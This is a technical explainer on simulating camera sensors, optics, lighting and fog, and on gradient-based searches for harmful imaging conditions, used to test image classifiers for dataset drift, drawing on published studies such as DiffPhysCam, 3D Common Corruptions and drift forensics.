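The following table uses invented but plausible values: a signal of 1,600 electrons at f/4 and 1/100 s, read noise of 5 electrons, a capacity of 16,000 electrons, and a gain of 0.25 units per electron at ISO 100. It ignores heat and sets the black level to zero.

| Aperture | Exposure (s) | ISO | Electrons | SNR | Average reading |
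|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f/2 | 1/100 | 100 | 6,400 | 79.8 | 1,600 |
| f/4 | 1/100 | 100 | 1,600 | 39.7 | 400 |
| f/16 | 1/100 | 100 | 100 | 8.9 | 25 |
| f/16 | 1/100 | 1600 | 100 | 8.9 | 400 |
| f/16 | 0.64 | 100 | 6,400 | 79.8 | 1,600 |
| f/4 | 1/100 | 1600 | 1,600 | Saturated | 4,095 |

Going from f/2 to f/16 shrinks the defocus blur from 80 pixels to 10, but it also cuts the light by a factor of 64 and the SNR from 79.8 to 8.9. Raising the ISO restores the brightness but not the SNR, although in many real cameras it improves the SNR slightly because some of the read noise enters after amplification. Lengthening the exposure to 0.64 seconds restores both, but anything that moves during that time will smear.

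The second and fourth rows have the same average reading, but their SNRs differ by more than a factor of four. A test that only brightens or darkens finished pictures would not distinguish them. *Does AI Understand Imaging?* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that process images, separates the causes by varying the photon count with read noise fixed, then read noise with the photon count fixed, then both together.

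Developers can apply the model to real raw data if they account for the noise already there. Suppose they want to turn the 1,600-electron exposure into one of 100 electrons. Dividing every reading by 16 also divides the noise, from about 40 electrons to 2.5, whereas a real exposure of 100 electrons would have 11.2. The program has to add noise with a standard deviation of 10.9 electrons to make up the difference, because the variances of independent noise sources add. It cannot simulate a brighter exposure exactly, because it cannot separate the noise in each reading from the signal.

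### DiffPhysCam

Chen, Batagoda and Negrut (2025), in *DiffPhysCam*, combined these models of optics and sensors in a camera simulator for robotics. It starts from a computer-generated scene and works through six steps:

1. A renderer produces the image that an ideal pinhole camera would see, with the lens's geometric distortion. For motion blur, it follows light rays at random moments during the exposure.
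2. A vignetting layer darkens the corners.
3. A defocus layer blurs each point according to its distance, using the thin-lens formula.
4. A layer called the aggregator converts light into charge, using the aperture, exposure time and pixel size.
5. A noise layer adds heat-related noise, shot noise and read noise.
6. A response layer applies the ISO gain and produces a 16-bit raw image.

The layers after the renderer are differentiable, and most have an adjustable factor that corrects for differences between the layer's formula and a real camera. Chen and colleagues set these factors by photographing test objects with an industrial camera and a 5 mm lens, building virtual copies of the set-ups and adjusting the simulator until it matched the photographs. The simulator leaves out diffraction, chromatic aberration, coma and astigmatism.

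| Effect | Test object | Match after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vignetting | White paper, average of 20 photographs | Formula explains 60% of the variation |
| Defocus | Black-and-white edge, 25 combinations of distance and focus | Mean error of 18% in the width of the blurred edge |
| Exposure and colour | Colour charts in a white box, 216 camera settings | Mean errors of 0.049 (red), 0.063 (green) and 0.107 (blue), apparently on a scale from 0 to 1 |
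| Motion blur | Spinning disk, three speeds and six exposure times | Mean error of 2.4% in the width of the blurred edge |
| Noise | Six grey patches, one camera setting | No error figure; final adjustment by eye |

The 18% defocus error is for a bell-shaped blur, which fitted better than a uniform one (25%). Individual errors reached 58%. The simulated motion blur matched well only after the team made the simulated exposure 28% longer than the camera's nominal one, which probably compensates for something the model lacks. The team measured all these errors on the photographs it used for calibration, so they measure how well the formulas can fit this camera. Errors in new conditions could be larger.

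Noise is the weakest part of the simulation. In the model, the variance of the sensor readings, corrected for ISO, should rise linearly with their mean, and the line's slope and intercept give the two noise parameters. Measurements at different camera settings did not fall on one line, so Chen and colleagues used a single camera setting and then adjusted the parameters until the pictures looked right. A developer testing a classifier in dim light, where read noise matters most, would need a better calibration.

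The team also reconstructed two real scenes in 3D from photographs and compared the rendered views with other photographs of the same scenes. They turned off all noise except the average effect of heat, and measured pixel error with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher is better. The two scenes scored 8.36 and 9.49 with the full camera model, slightly higher without the defocus layer (8.53 and 9.55), and slightly lower without any camera model (8.24 and 9.35).

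These differences are small compared with the total error. In three artificial scenes, DiffPhysCam generated the reference images, so the camera model was exactly right, yet the scores were still only about 8.5 to 11. Most of the error must therefore come from the reconstructed shapes and materials, so the comparison can't show how faithful the simulated camera is.

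## Simulating light and scenes

When Chen and colleagues rebuilt real scenes for DiffPhysCam, wrong shapes and materials caused far more error than the simulated camera did. The same problem affects tests of a classifier under new lighting, because a lamp's effect depends on the objects it shines on. A program can blur a photograph or change its white balance without information about the objects in it, but it needs their shapes and materials to simulate moving a lamp.

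Each pixel of a finished photograph mixes illumination, surface material and shape. For a matte surface, and leaving out constants,

brightness = E · ρ · cos θ

where E is the strength of the light, ρ is the share of light the surface reflects, and θ is the angle between the light's direction and the perpendicular to the surface. Suppose E is 1 and a photograph shows two sheets of paper, both with a brightness of 0.4. One is grey (ρ = 0.4) and faces the lamp. The other is white (ρ = 0.8) but is turned 60° away, which halves the light it receives. If the lamp moves so that it faces the white sheet and is 60° off the grey one, the white sheet brightens to 0.8 and the grey one darkens to 0.2. The two pixels were identical, so nobody could have predicted this from their values. The program would also have to remove the old shadows and fill in what they hid.

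Blood smears are easier to simulate. The sample is thin and the light comes through it from behind, so a dimmer lamp lowers all the readings in proportion. Simulating a change from a halogen lamp to an LED is harder, because the amount of light a stain passes at each wavelength can't be calculated from three colour readings. Two stains that look alike under one lamp can look different under the other.

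Developers can build a complete 3D scene in software, which gives them full control of the light but requires models of every object and material. Or they can keep a real photograph and estimate the distance from the camera to each part of the scene, which takes less work but leaves most of the original lighting in place.

### The rendering equation

Rendering means computing a picture from a description of a scene. Kajiya (1986), in *The Rendering Equation*, showed that the many rendering methods of the time were approximate solutions of one equation, which balances the light arriving at and leaving each surface. He wrote it for light passing between pairs of points. A common later form uses directions instead:

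L_o(x, ω_o) = L_e(x, ω_o) + ∫_H f(x, ω_i, ω_o) · L_i(x, ω_i) · cos θ_i dω_i

- **L_o** is the light that leaves point x in direction ω_o, for example towards the camera.
- **L_e** is the light that the surface emits by itself. It is zero unless x is on a lamp, a screen or something else that glows.
- **L_i** is the light that arrives at x from direction ω_i.
- **f** describes the material, by relating the light that arrives from ω_i to the light that leaves towards ω_o. Its full name is the bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF). For matte paint it is the constant ρ/π, while for polished metal it has a sharp peak near the mirror direction.
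- **cos θ_i** accounts for light that arrives at a slant and spreads over a larger area.
- **The integral** adds up the light from every direction in H, the half-sphere above the surface.

The term L_i is difficult to compute because light that reaches a table from a wall must first leave the wall, so the unknown quantity, outgoing light, appears on both sides of the equation. Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself gives the solution as a sum of emitted light, light reflected once, light reflected twice and so on.

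*The Light Transport Equation*, a chapter of an online rendering textbook, works this out for the inside of a glowing matte sphere:

L = L_e (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = L_e / (1 − ρ)

If the surface reflects half the light, the total is 2 L_e, and a program that stops after one reflection computes 1.5 L_e, or 75% of the total. If the surface reflects 80%, the total is 5 L_e and the same program computes 36% of it. Ignoring indirect light may therefore do little harm in a dark warehouse, but it would make the shadows in a white-walled laboratory much too dark.

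Programs can calculate the light in a scene exactly only when the scene is very simple. For other scenes, they usually follow random light paths and average the results, a method called path tracing. The average is noisy, and halving the noise takes four times as many paths. A test image can therefore contain grain that comes from the renderer, not from any sensor.

Faster methods drop parts of the equation. Kajiya describes an early one that ignored shadows and all light reflected more than once. *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) explains that programs still save time by leaving out light that bounces from one surface to another, which makes the images less photorealistic. Even Kajiya's full equation treats light as rays, so it excludes diffraction, and it assumes clear air between surfaces, so fog needs extra terms.

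### Describing the light

Before a program can compute L_i, somebody has to specify where the light comes from. The simplest description is a point light, which has a position and a strength I. Because all its light reaches x from one direction, the integral becomes a single product:

L_o = f · (I/r²) · cos θ · V

Here r is the distance to the lamp, and V is 1 if the lamp is visible from x and 0 if something blocks it. Moving the lamp from one metre to two metres away cuts the light to a quarter. The shadows have perfectly sharp edges, unlike those cast by real lamps, which have some width.

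An environment map is a panoramic picture of the light arriving from every direction. A photographer can make one by taking several exposures of a mirrored ball. The map captures light from windows, sky and coloured walls together, which would take many point lights to imitate. Programs usually treat everything in the map as infinitely far away, so the same light falls on every part of the scene. This approximation is more accurate for a car under an open sky than for a cup beside a desk lamp.

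Spherical harmonics are a standard set of smooth patterns on a sphere, and they can summarise an environment map in a few numbers:

L_i(ω) ≈ Σ_{l=0}^{2} Σ_{m=−l}^{l} c_{lm} Y_{lm}(ω)

The first pattern, Y_00, is constant and sets the average brightness. The next three describe which side the light comes from, and the last five add broad variations. Nine coefficients c_{lm} per colour usually reproduce the shading of a simple matte object to within a few percent. The three colours therefore need 27 numbers, compared with 1.5 million for a colour map of 1,000 × 500 pixels. Having so few settings makes it easier for a program to search for harmful lighting. But smooth patterns cannot represent a small bright lamp, so a test built on them would miss failures caused by hard shadows or glints.

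### Rendering a complete scene

In *Simulations for Validation of Vision Systems*, Veeravasarapu, Hota and colleagues (2015) reviewed conflicting evidence about whether rendered pictures are useful for developing vision systems. One team had found that training depth and motion estimators on crudely shaded pictures was counterproductive when the estimators were used on real ones. Another had found that several methods of describing image features ranked in the same order in a photorealistic virtual city as on real photographs. Veeravasarapu and colleagues argued that both results could be right, because a simulation good enough to rank methods may still be too crude to predict their scores.

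A platform built on Blender, a free 3D graphics program, tracks light from the source to the surfaces, through the air and into a simulated sensor. A script can change the objects, materials, lamps, weather and camera.

As a trial, they tested an assumption that some surveillance software relies on to tell a new object from a change in the light. The assumption is that a lighting change may brighten or darken a patch of the picture but won't alter which of its pixels are brighter than others. They measured how well this order held between a reference picture and a changed one, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), then repeated the measurement on public videos of similar conditions.

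| Part of the picture | Condition | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | Daylight | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| All types | Fog | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| All types | Night | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Corners | Changing overall light | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Matte surfaces | Changing overall light | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Edges | Changing overall light | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Uniform areas | Changing overall light | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Covered by another object | Changing overall light | 0.26 | 0.26 |
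| Shadow boundaries | Changing overall light | 0.09 | 0.60 |

Daylight, fog and night ranked in the same order in the simulation and the real videos, though three conditions would match by chance one time in six. The types of patch agreed less well, with only ten of the 15 possible pairs in the same order. An engineer relying on the simulation would have concluded that the assumption fails almost completely at shadow boundaries, where it held fairly well in the real videos. Veeravasarapu and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to mismatches between the virtual and real scenes and to limited realism. Their path tracing used 200 samples, which left grain that disturbed the pixel order in shadows and uniform areas.

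The platform's scenes were also limited to streets laid out at right angles, with a small stock of objects and textures. It simulated rain as falling drops that didn't wet the road or blur into streaks during the camera's exposure.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LychSim*, applied the idea with much better graphics. Their simulator runs on Unreal Engine 5, software for making video games, and uses indoor and outdoor scenes that artists made for its marketplace. Researchers control it through short Python commands. LychSim has settings for:

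- directional and ambient light
- fog visibility
- rain
- camera position, including unusual viewpoints
- how much of an object others hide
- how crowded the scene is, and whether similar objects stand close together

Simulation also produces exact labels for every image, such as each object's outline, its distance and how much of it is hidden. Ma and colleagues argue that models trained on web images have reduced the need for synthetic training data, but that researchers still need simulation for controlled tests.

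In their own robustness test, Ma and colleagues tested Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in pictures, and varied only the viewpoint. A search program moved the camera over a sphere around an object, seeking viewpoints where the model's outline overlapped least with the true one. It learned where to move through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The search found failures on common objects in simple surroundings, but the researchers present these as examples and give no failure rate. In other case studies, they discuss LychSim as a source of test and training data, and use language models to furnish virtual rooms, sometimes with colliding objects. None of these studies tests how changing the light, fog or rain affects a model, so LychSim's usefulness for lighting drift is so far inferred from the settings it offers.

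Game engines have to draw pictures quickly, so they usually approximate indirect light. Artists often set the materials by eye, so their reflectance may differ from the real material's measured values. A robot maker could accept these errors for a first test in an office, where the marketplace already supplies the chairs. A blood-cell laboratory would have to build its own stained cells, with the right absorption at each wavelength and the right nucleus for each label. Such errors matter less if the classifier's failures on rendered images also occur with real objects, which researchers have checked for 3DB, a similar tool.

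### Adding depth to a photograph

Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, start from real photographs instead. They created 20 corruptions, most of which depend on the shape of the scene. Their main test set uses 16,000 indoor pictures that come with 3D scans. For four of the effects, the programs work as follows:

- **Refocusing.** The program cuts the picture into layers by distance, chooses one region to keep sharp, blurs each layer according to its distance from that region, and puts the layers back together. A flat defocus filter blurs everything equally.
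- **Camera motion.** The program turns the picture into a cloud of coloured points, moves a virtual camera through it and combines the views. Where the movement uncovers something the original camera couldn't see, another program invents the missing part.
- **Lighting.** Blender adds lamps to a 3D model of the room and computes their effect. A lamp at the camera imitates a flash, and lamps outside the view cast shadows into it.
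- **Fog.** The program mixes each pixel with the colour of the fog, in a proportion that depends on distance.

When a camera moves sideways, a simulation that includes depth blurs near objects more than distant ones, whereas flat motion blur smears both by the same amount. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels slides two centimetres sideways during the exposure, an object two metres away smears across 1,000 × 0.02/2 = 10 pixels, and an object 20 metres away smears across only one.

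The lighting corruptions need a full 3D model because a depth estimate covers only the surfaces the camera sees. It omits the back of a sofa, for example, which affects the shadow on the floor. Kar and colleagues demonstrate refocusing and fog on ordinary collections such as ImageNet, using distances estimated by a network called MiDaS. Estimated depth therefore makes these two effects possible for almost any photograph, but not lighting changes, which are the hardest drift to simulate. Even a perfect 3D model gives only the shape of the scene, and separating the colour of its surfaces from the original light remains a problem.

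### Fog and errors in estimated depth

Kar and colleagues use the standard formula for fog:

I = R · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β d)

R is the clear picture, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance in metres, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through. The attenuation β sets the density of the fog. With β = 0.05 per metre, 61% (e^(−0.5)) of the light from an object 10 metres away gets through, but only 8% (e^(−2.5)) from one 50 metres away. Visibility in this fog is about 60 metres by the usual meteorological definition, so a developer can choose β to match the visibility in a weather report.

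Take a dark car with a brightness of 0.1, a white van with 0.7, and fog with 0.8:

| Distance | Light that arrives | Dark car | White van | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10 m | 61% | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 50 m | 8% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 50 m, estimated as 25 m | 29% | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

Flat fog has the same effect at every distance. If it lets 61% of the light through everywhere, the vehicles at 50 metres keep a difference of 0.36, seven times what they should have. Recognising them therefore doesn't show that a classifier can cope with fog of that density.

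The last row shows how an error in estimated depth spoils a test case. If the software puts both vehicles at half their true distance, the contrast is more than three times too high and the test is too easy. Halving every distance in the picture does less damage. Because only the product β · d matters, the picture is then correct for fog half as dense, and only its severity label is wrong. Networks such as MiDaS estimate relative distances, so somebody has to choose the scale anyway. Errors at the edges of objects are more worrying. If the software gives a strip of distant background the same depth as a pedestrian, the strip stays clear and leaves an outline around the pedestrian that real fog would hide. In a refocused picture, the same mistake leaves a sharp rim around a blurred object.

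The formula also assumes that fog has the same density and brightness everywhere. Veeravasarapu and colleagues' equation produces a glow around headlights by using separate terms for light that the air scatters once and light that it scatters many times. Kar and colleagues' formula replaces these terms with the constant A, which is reasonable by day but poor for a street with lamps. The formula also assumes linear intensities, so applying it directly to a gamma-corrected photograph adds the same kind of error as blurring one.

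Kar and colleagues tested how much depth errors matter by making 1,280 corrupted pictures of virtual rooms twice, once with true distances and once with MiDaS's estimates. They ran a network that predicts surface normals, the direction each surface faces, on both versions and found a correlation of 0.79 between its errors. That leaves nearly 40% of the variation in one set of errors unexplained by the other, so estimated depth is safer for measuring average error over many pictures than for judging a single one.

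### Comparisons and training

Kar and colleagues matched the severity of their 3D corruptions to that of the flat ones, using a measure of how much of a picture's structure survives. They then checked whether pictures that were hard under one corruption were also hard under another. The average correlation was 0.32 between two flat corruptions, 0.28 between two 3D ones and 0.30 between a flat one and a 3D one. The 3D corruptions are therefore about as different from the flat ones as the flat ones are from each other. They add variety, but these correlations don't measure realism.

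On ImageNet, 2D and 3D corruptions gave similar overall trends, with some exceptions. The training method ANT beat AugMix on 2D corruptions but only equalled it on 3D ones. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helped much more on 2D corruptions than on 3D ones.

To test realism, Kar and colleagues compared their refocused pictures with 200 made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program used by film-makers. The surface-normal network's errors on the two sets had a correlation of 0.80, clearly higher than with flat defocus blur. But After Effects also refocuses an existing picture, so the comparison is with a better editing tool, not with a full rendering or a real lens. The comparison also doesn't cover motion, lighting or fog.

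They also trained the surface-normal network on corrupted pictures, adding refocusing, camera motion and lighting to the flat corruptions. Refocusing a batch of 128 small pictures took 0.87 seconds, compared with 0.54 for flat blur. Lower errors are better:

| Test pictures | No corruptions in training | Flat only | Flat and 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat corruptions | 6.43 | 5.78 | 5.32 |
| 3D corruptions | 6.13 | 5.94 | 5.42 |
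| After Effects refocusing | 7.84 | 6.50 | 4.94 |
| Uncorrupted web photographs (degrees) | 24.42 | 23.67 | 24.65 |

Training on 2D corruptions lowered the error on 3D corruptions by only 3%, and adding 3D corruptions to the training lowered it by a further 9%. The largest reduction, 24%, was on After Effects refocusing, which resembles one of the added corruptions. Errors on the 2D set also fell by 8%, so some of the benefit may come from more varied training images rather than from the 3D geometry.

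On uncorrupted photographs, the network with 3D training did about one degree worse than the one with only flat training, although Kar and colleagues note that scores on this collection can vary a lot. They also tried the network on photographs from their own camera and on YouTube videos. Its predictions there looked sharper and more accurate, but they had no correct answers to score them against. All the measured gains on corrupted pictures are therefore for simulated corruptions and a task other than classification.

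## Using gradients to find harmful camera and lighting conditions

A simulator of lamps, lenses and sensors has too many settings for anyone to test every combination. Ten values for each of seven settings make 10⁷ combinations, which would take 116 days to test at one second each. Oala and colleagues' adjustable data model has 78 settings, which would require 10⁷⁸ tests at ten values each. A coarser grid saves time but can miss a narrow range of settings in which the classifier fails.

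If the data model is differentiable, an engineer can use the classifier's error to search for harmful settings. One backward pass shows how the error changes with each of the 78 settings, so the engineer can repeatedly move every setting a little in the direction that raises the error. A hundred such steps take roughly as much computing as 300 ordinary tests. Oala and colleagues call this search drift forensics because it is used to find the camera settings that would cause a failure.

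### The objective

Their search solves

minimise over θ̃: λ ‖V − Ṽ‖² − L(Ṽ, Y)

V is the set of images that the data model produces from the raw data with its normal settings θ, and Ṽ is the set it produces from the same raw data with the changed settings θ̃. Y holds the true labels, and L is the task model's loss. The term ‖V − Ṽ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the two sets, and λ sets the weight of this term. Because the loss has a minus sign, minimising the expression pushes the loss up, while the λ term keeps the changed images close to the originals.

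The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the task model on normally processed pictures, then leave it unchanged.
2. Process a batch of raw images with the normal settings and again with the changed ones.
3. Compute the objective, then carry its slope back through the classifier and the image signal processor (ISP) to the settings.
4. Move the settings a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and return to step 2. Oala and colleagues made 20 passes through the data.
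5. Measure accuracy on test images with the final settings, and repeat the search for other values of λ.

At the start the two sets of pictures are identical, so the difference term is zero and so is its slope. The first step therefore follows the classifier's loss alone, and the penalty begins to matter only as the pictures move apart. The following invented numbers illustrate the effect of λ:

| Settings | Squared difference | Loss | Objective at λ = 0.2 | Objective at λ = 0.05 |
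|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| A | 1 | 0.9 | −0.70 | −0.85 |
| B | 4 | 1.2 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

Lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.05 shifts the best choice from A, a mild change that does some harm, to B, which does more harm but alters the pictures more.

The loss is a proxy for the number of mistakes. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a picture whose true label gets a probability of 0.0001 adds about 9.2 to the total, as much as ten pictures whose true labels each get 0.4. A search can therefore raise the loss by making the classifier more confident in a few errors without causing many new ones, so step 5 has to measure accuracy separately.

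### One condition for every image

Most research on fooling classifiers alters each image separately. Phan and colleagues, cited by Oala and colleagues, also sent gradients back through a differentiable ISP, but used them to add a tailored pattern of noise to each raw image. For 100 raw images of 256 × 256 pixels, such an attack can adjust 6.5 million numbers, whereas drift forensics adjusts 78 numbers shared by all the images.

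That restriction makes the result useful to engineers, because a harmful black level is a camera property that they can look up, avoid or correct. They can learn little from a successful per-image attack about what will happen when a laboratory replaces its equipment, since no ordinary camera adds a different, carefully chosen noise pattern to each cell image.

### Results for blood cells and cars

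Oala and colleagues ran the search on a ResNet18 that classifies white blood cells, first letting all the settings change and then only those of one processing step at a time. Accuracy fell as they lowered λ. It fell furthest when all the settings could change, as expected, since a joint search can reach everything that a single-step search can. Among the single steps, changing black level correction and denoising reduced accuracy the most.

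Larger changes to the pictures did not always reduce accuracy more. At one value of λ, the search over denoising changed the pictures almost twice as much as the search over black level, but lowered accuracy by about a third less. Changing the sharpening filter altered the pictures without lowering accuracy.

Gamma correction may explain part of the black level's effect, though the experiment did not isolate this cause. Suppose the offset is too high by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring the processing steps between black-level subtraction and gamma correction, a dark pixel with a linear intensity of 0.04 drops from 0.23 to 0.17 in the finished picture, while a bright one at 0.64 drops only from 0.82 to 0.80. The squared change is nearly 30 times as large in the dark pixel. In a picture of a dark nucleus on a bright background, such an error adds little to the total difference but falls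 mostly on the nucleus, the part that distinguishes the cell types.

The network that outlines cars in drone photographs lost less performance than the classifier. Oala and colleagues suggest that classification is inherently less stable, because a small change can switch a picture's label.

This ranking of risks comes from one network and one set of 940 cell images, so it doesn't establish that black level is dangerous for classifiers in general. The comparison between steps is also uneven, because denoising has 25 adjustable weights while black level has only four settings, and a fixed number of passes may change one group of settings more than another. Even with only four settings, black level did as much harm as almost anything else in the pipeline, so it is sensible for this laboratory to check it.

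### Harmful lighting

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, had earlier applied the same principle to light. They built a differentiable renderer, a program that draws a 3D scene and also computes how each pixel would change with the lighting or with the shape of an object. They described the light with spherical harmonics, the smooth patterns introduced earlier, using 49 coefficients for each of the three colours. With U for these 147 numbers, I for the rendered image and C for a cost that falls as the classifier's error rises, the chain rule gives

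∂C/∂U = (∂C/∂I) · (∂I/∂U)

The classifier supplies the first factor and the renderer the second. The second is easy to compute for a matte surface, because each pixel's brightness is a weighted sum of the coefficients, so its slope with respect to a coefficient is simply that coefficient's weight. The program then updates the light by

U ← U − γ · ∂C/∂U

where γ is the size of the step. A search usually took fewer than ten steps and a few seconds. An earlier method, which put a neural network in place of the renderer, needed 12 minutes on average.

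The method is fast because it simplifies the rendering equation. It assumes that all materials are matte, all lamps are far away, and light reflects only once before reaching the camera. The search therefore cannot find failures that depend on glare from polished metal, a desk lamp close to the object, or light bouncing off a white wall.

Starting from a real-world lighting condition, Liu and colleagues searched for lighting that would fool ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet. The network had recognised a T-shirt with 86% confidence, but under the altered lighting its top prediction was "miniskirt" (28%), followed by "t-shirt" (21%). Another search found lighting that made the network classify a street sign as a "water tower".

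They also looked for a single light that would fool the network from several camera positions, by summing the loss over those positions. To check whether such a light would also work from other positions, they sampled 500 correctly classified views of an object, used a few in the search and tested the resulting light on the rest. They did the same with small changes to the object's shape.

| Views used in the search | Views fooled by the new light (%) | Views fooled by the new shape (%) |
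|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 64.2 | 3.6 |

A light found using five viewpoints fooled the network from nearly two thirds of the views, so a robot that moves around an object for a second look could misclassify it again. The altered shapes rarely fooled the network from views other than those used to make them. Changing the shape alters the object itself, so it is not dataset drift in the sense used here, but the comparison shows that a light can fool the network from many more views.

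Lights and shapes found with ResNet also fooled other networks. The lights fooled DenseNet in 43.5% of cases and AlexNet in 81.2%. These figures may somewhat overstate the harm from the light, because Liu and colleagues chose scenes that ResNet labelled correctly under the original light, and the older networks may have mislabelled some of them even then.

Liu and colleagues also restricted the lighting to skylight, using a model that describes sun and weather with three parameters. Harmful lighting became harder to find, but they still found examples. For a developer of outdoor cameras, these failures matter more than failures under an arbitrary mixture of 147 coefficients, because such skies might occur in practice.

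### Moving the search into realistic simulators

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) objected in *MeshAdv* that people can see the lighting changes made by Liu and colleagues, whereas the shape changes in *MeshAdv* were almost unnoticeable. Visibility is a drawback when studying secret attacks but not when studying drift, because a new lamp is usually visible too. Their more serious objection was that Liu and colleagues had written their own renderer, so it was hard to tell whether the network failed because of the scene or because of some peculiarity of the renderer.

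Xiao and colleagues searched with a fast differentiable renderer, then tested the altered objects in a slower, photorealistic one that handles shadows and light reflected between surfaces. When they did not know the second renderer's settings, they estimated the camera position from the object's outline and the lighting from its shading. They varied both estimates at random during the search so that success would not depend on getting them exactly right. They report that their altered objects could fool a network in the second renderer too. A developer can test a harmful light the same way and discard any failure that disappears in a better renderer.

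Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, went further and put a realistic simulator inside the search. Their software, UNDREAM, links Unreal Engine 5, which draws convincing streets and weather but cannot compute gradients, with Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer that lacks moving crowds and complex weather. UNDREAM makes a copy of the scene in Mitsuba for each frame, with the camera and the object in the same positions. Each round then works as follows:

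1. Unreal Engine draws the scene, and the model under test makes its predictions.
2. The program computes the loss and its slope with respect to each pixel.
3. Mitsuba converts these slopes into changes to the pattern on the object's surface.
4. The new pattern goes back into Unreal Engine for the next round.

Earlier researchers often designed such patterns outside the simulator and then pasted them into it, where the lighting changed the colours and spoiled the effect. With UNDREAM, a network's classification accuracy fell from 100% to 9.5% on the example scenes.

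That fall is weak evidence about the effects of cameras or weather, because UNDREAM uses gradients to change only the pattern painted on the object, with no limit on how strange it looks. Users choose the rain, time of day and lamps themselves. Searching for harmful weather in the same way would require a differentiable copy of the rain and street lamps as well as the object, which Mitsuba does not offer. So far, UNDREAM contributes to drift testing by linking the two programs, and others could extend that link to lighting.

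### A small change is not always a plausible one

Oala and colleagues' search objective does not guarantee that the settings it finds are plausible, although they describe them as changes that a different camera might make. Their definition allows each setting to be any real number, so only the penalty on image difference limits the search. That penalty measures how much the images change, not how likely the change is.

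A physically plausible change can have a larger squared difference than an implausible one. Brightening every value in a 256 × 256 colour picture by 0.05, as a slightly stronger lamp might, gives a squared difference of about 490. Changing 6,000 of the values by 0.2 gives only 240, even if no equipment would produce that change. A search with this penalty would favour the second change if both did equal harm. The 25 denoising weights are a likely source of implausible changes because their definition doesn't keep them positive or symmetrical. A search can therefore turn the denoising filter into one that shifts the picture sideways or doubles its edges.

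Liu and colleagues argue that spherical harmonics keep the lighting natural because they leave out abrupt changes between directions. But smooth lighting can still be unnatural. Each colour has its own coefficients, so the search can produce green light from the left and magenta from the right. Unless the program prevents it, the sum of the harmonics can also be negative in some directions, which is physically impossible.

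Limits on the settings themselves are a better safeguard. If black levels in the service records of twenty microscopes range from 0.010 to 0.016, the engineer can restrict the search to that range by resetting any value outside it to the nearest limit. Limits should also cover combinations of settings, since a camera that strongly amplifies dim light usually applies strong denoising too. Oala and colleagues' code lets users replace the penalty with other constraints.

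### When the search finds nothing

A gradient gives only the slope at the current settings, so a search that follows it can stop at a local optimum, a point worse for the classifier than its neighbours, and miss a far worse one. Suppose a classifier's loss is 0.3 at a white balance gain of 1.0. As the gain increases, the loss rises to a peak of 0.9 at 1.3. As the gain decreases, the loss dips to 0.2 at 0.9, then climbs to 2.0 at 0.5. A search that starts at 1.0 moves to 1.3 and stops, missing the higher loss at 0.5. Clipping can also stall a search, as explained earlier. A search cannot use gradients to move from one demosaicing algorithm to another, because no series of small steps connects them unless somebody builds one.

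Starting the search from many different settings reduces the risk of getting stuck in local optima but does not remove it. If a gradient search finds no harmful condition, there may be none, or the search may have started in the wrong place, taken steps of the wrong size or stopped too soon. Guaranteeing that none exists would require a proof that covers every setting in the range. Oala and colleagues mention formal verification, which seeks such proofs, only as a possible future use of their data models.

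Random search finds fewer failures but supports a clearer conclusion when it finds none. If a share p of the possible combinations of settings is harmful, the chance that n random trials all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. As in the earlier audit of 300 edits, 300 trials without a failure put p below about 1% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't depend on the number of settings, so it holds for 78 as well as for seven. But it applies only to the distribution the engineer sampled from, and random search can easily miss rare failures. If one combination in 10,000 is harmful, the engineer needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of finding one.

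Gradients are better than random sampling at finding such rare cases when a slope leads towards them. Liu and colleagues compared 10,000 lights found by gradients with random ones, allowing each coefficient to change by at most 0.1 in both cases. The gradient lights fooled the network more often. Since the limit was the same, the difference must come from the direction of the changes, not their size. However, the success rate is per light, and a random light takes less computing than one that needs several gradient steps.

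Black-box search lies between the two. It uses earlier results to choose each new trial but needs no gradients. A simple version tries 50 random settings, keeps the five that do the most harm, makes small random changes to those and repeats. LychSim's search for awkward viewpoints, described earlier, is of this kind, as is the derivative-free search that, according to Xiao and colleagues, an earlier team used on a renderer without gradients. Because black-box search needs only pictures and predictions, a developer can apply it to a secret ISP, a median filter or a real camera on a bench. However, it usually needs many more runs than a gradient search.

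A developer can combine these methods by using random trials to estimate how common failures are, running gradient searches from the worst of those trials to look for more harmful conditions, and using black-box search for the discrete choices. A harmful condition from any of these methods counts as a finding if it is plausible and lowers accuracy on images not used in the search.

### From a search to conditions of use

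Oala and colleagues imagine a company that trains a classifier and licenses it to a laboratory. The company runs drift forensics and gives the laboratory a "forensic signature", a record of which settings it may adjust and which it should leave alone. The laboratory then configures its camera software accordingly.

For a blood-cell classifier, with invented values, the resulting statement might read:

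| Condition | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Input | Raw data from the named camera, processed with the supplied software |
| Black level | Within 0.002 of the calibrated value |
| Denoising | Gaussian, width 0.4 to 0.6 pixels |
| Sharpening | Any of the supplied options |
| Expected accuracy | At least 80% on the reference cells |
| Not tested | Other lenses, lamps and stains |

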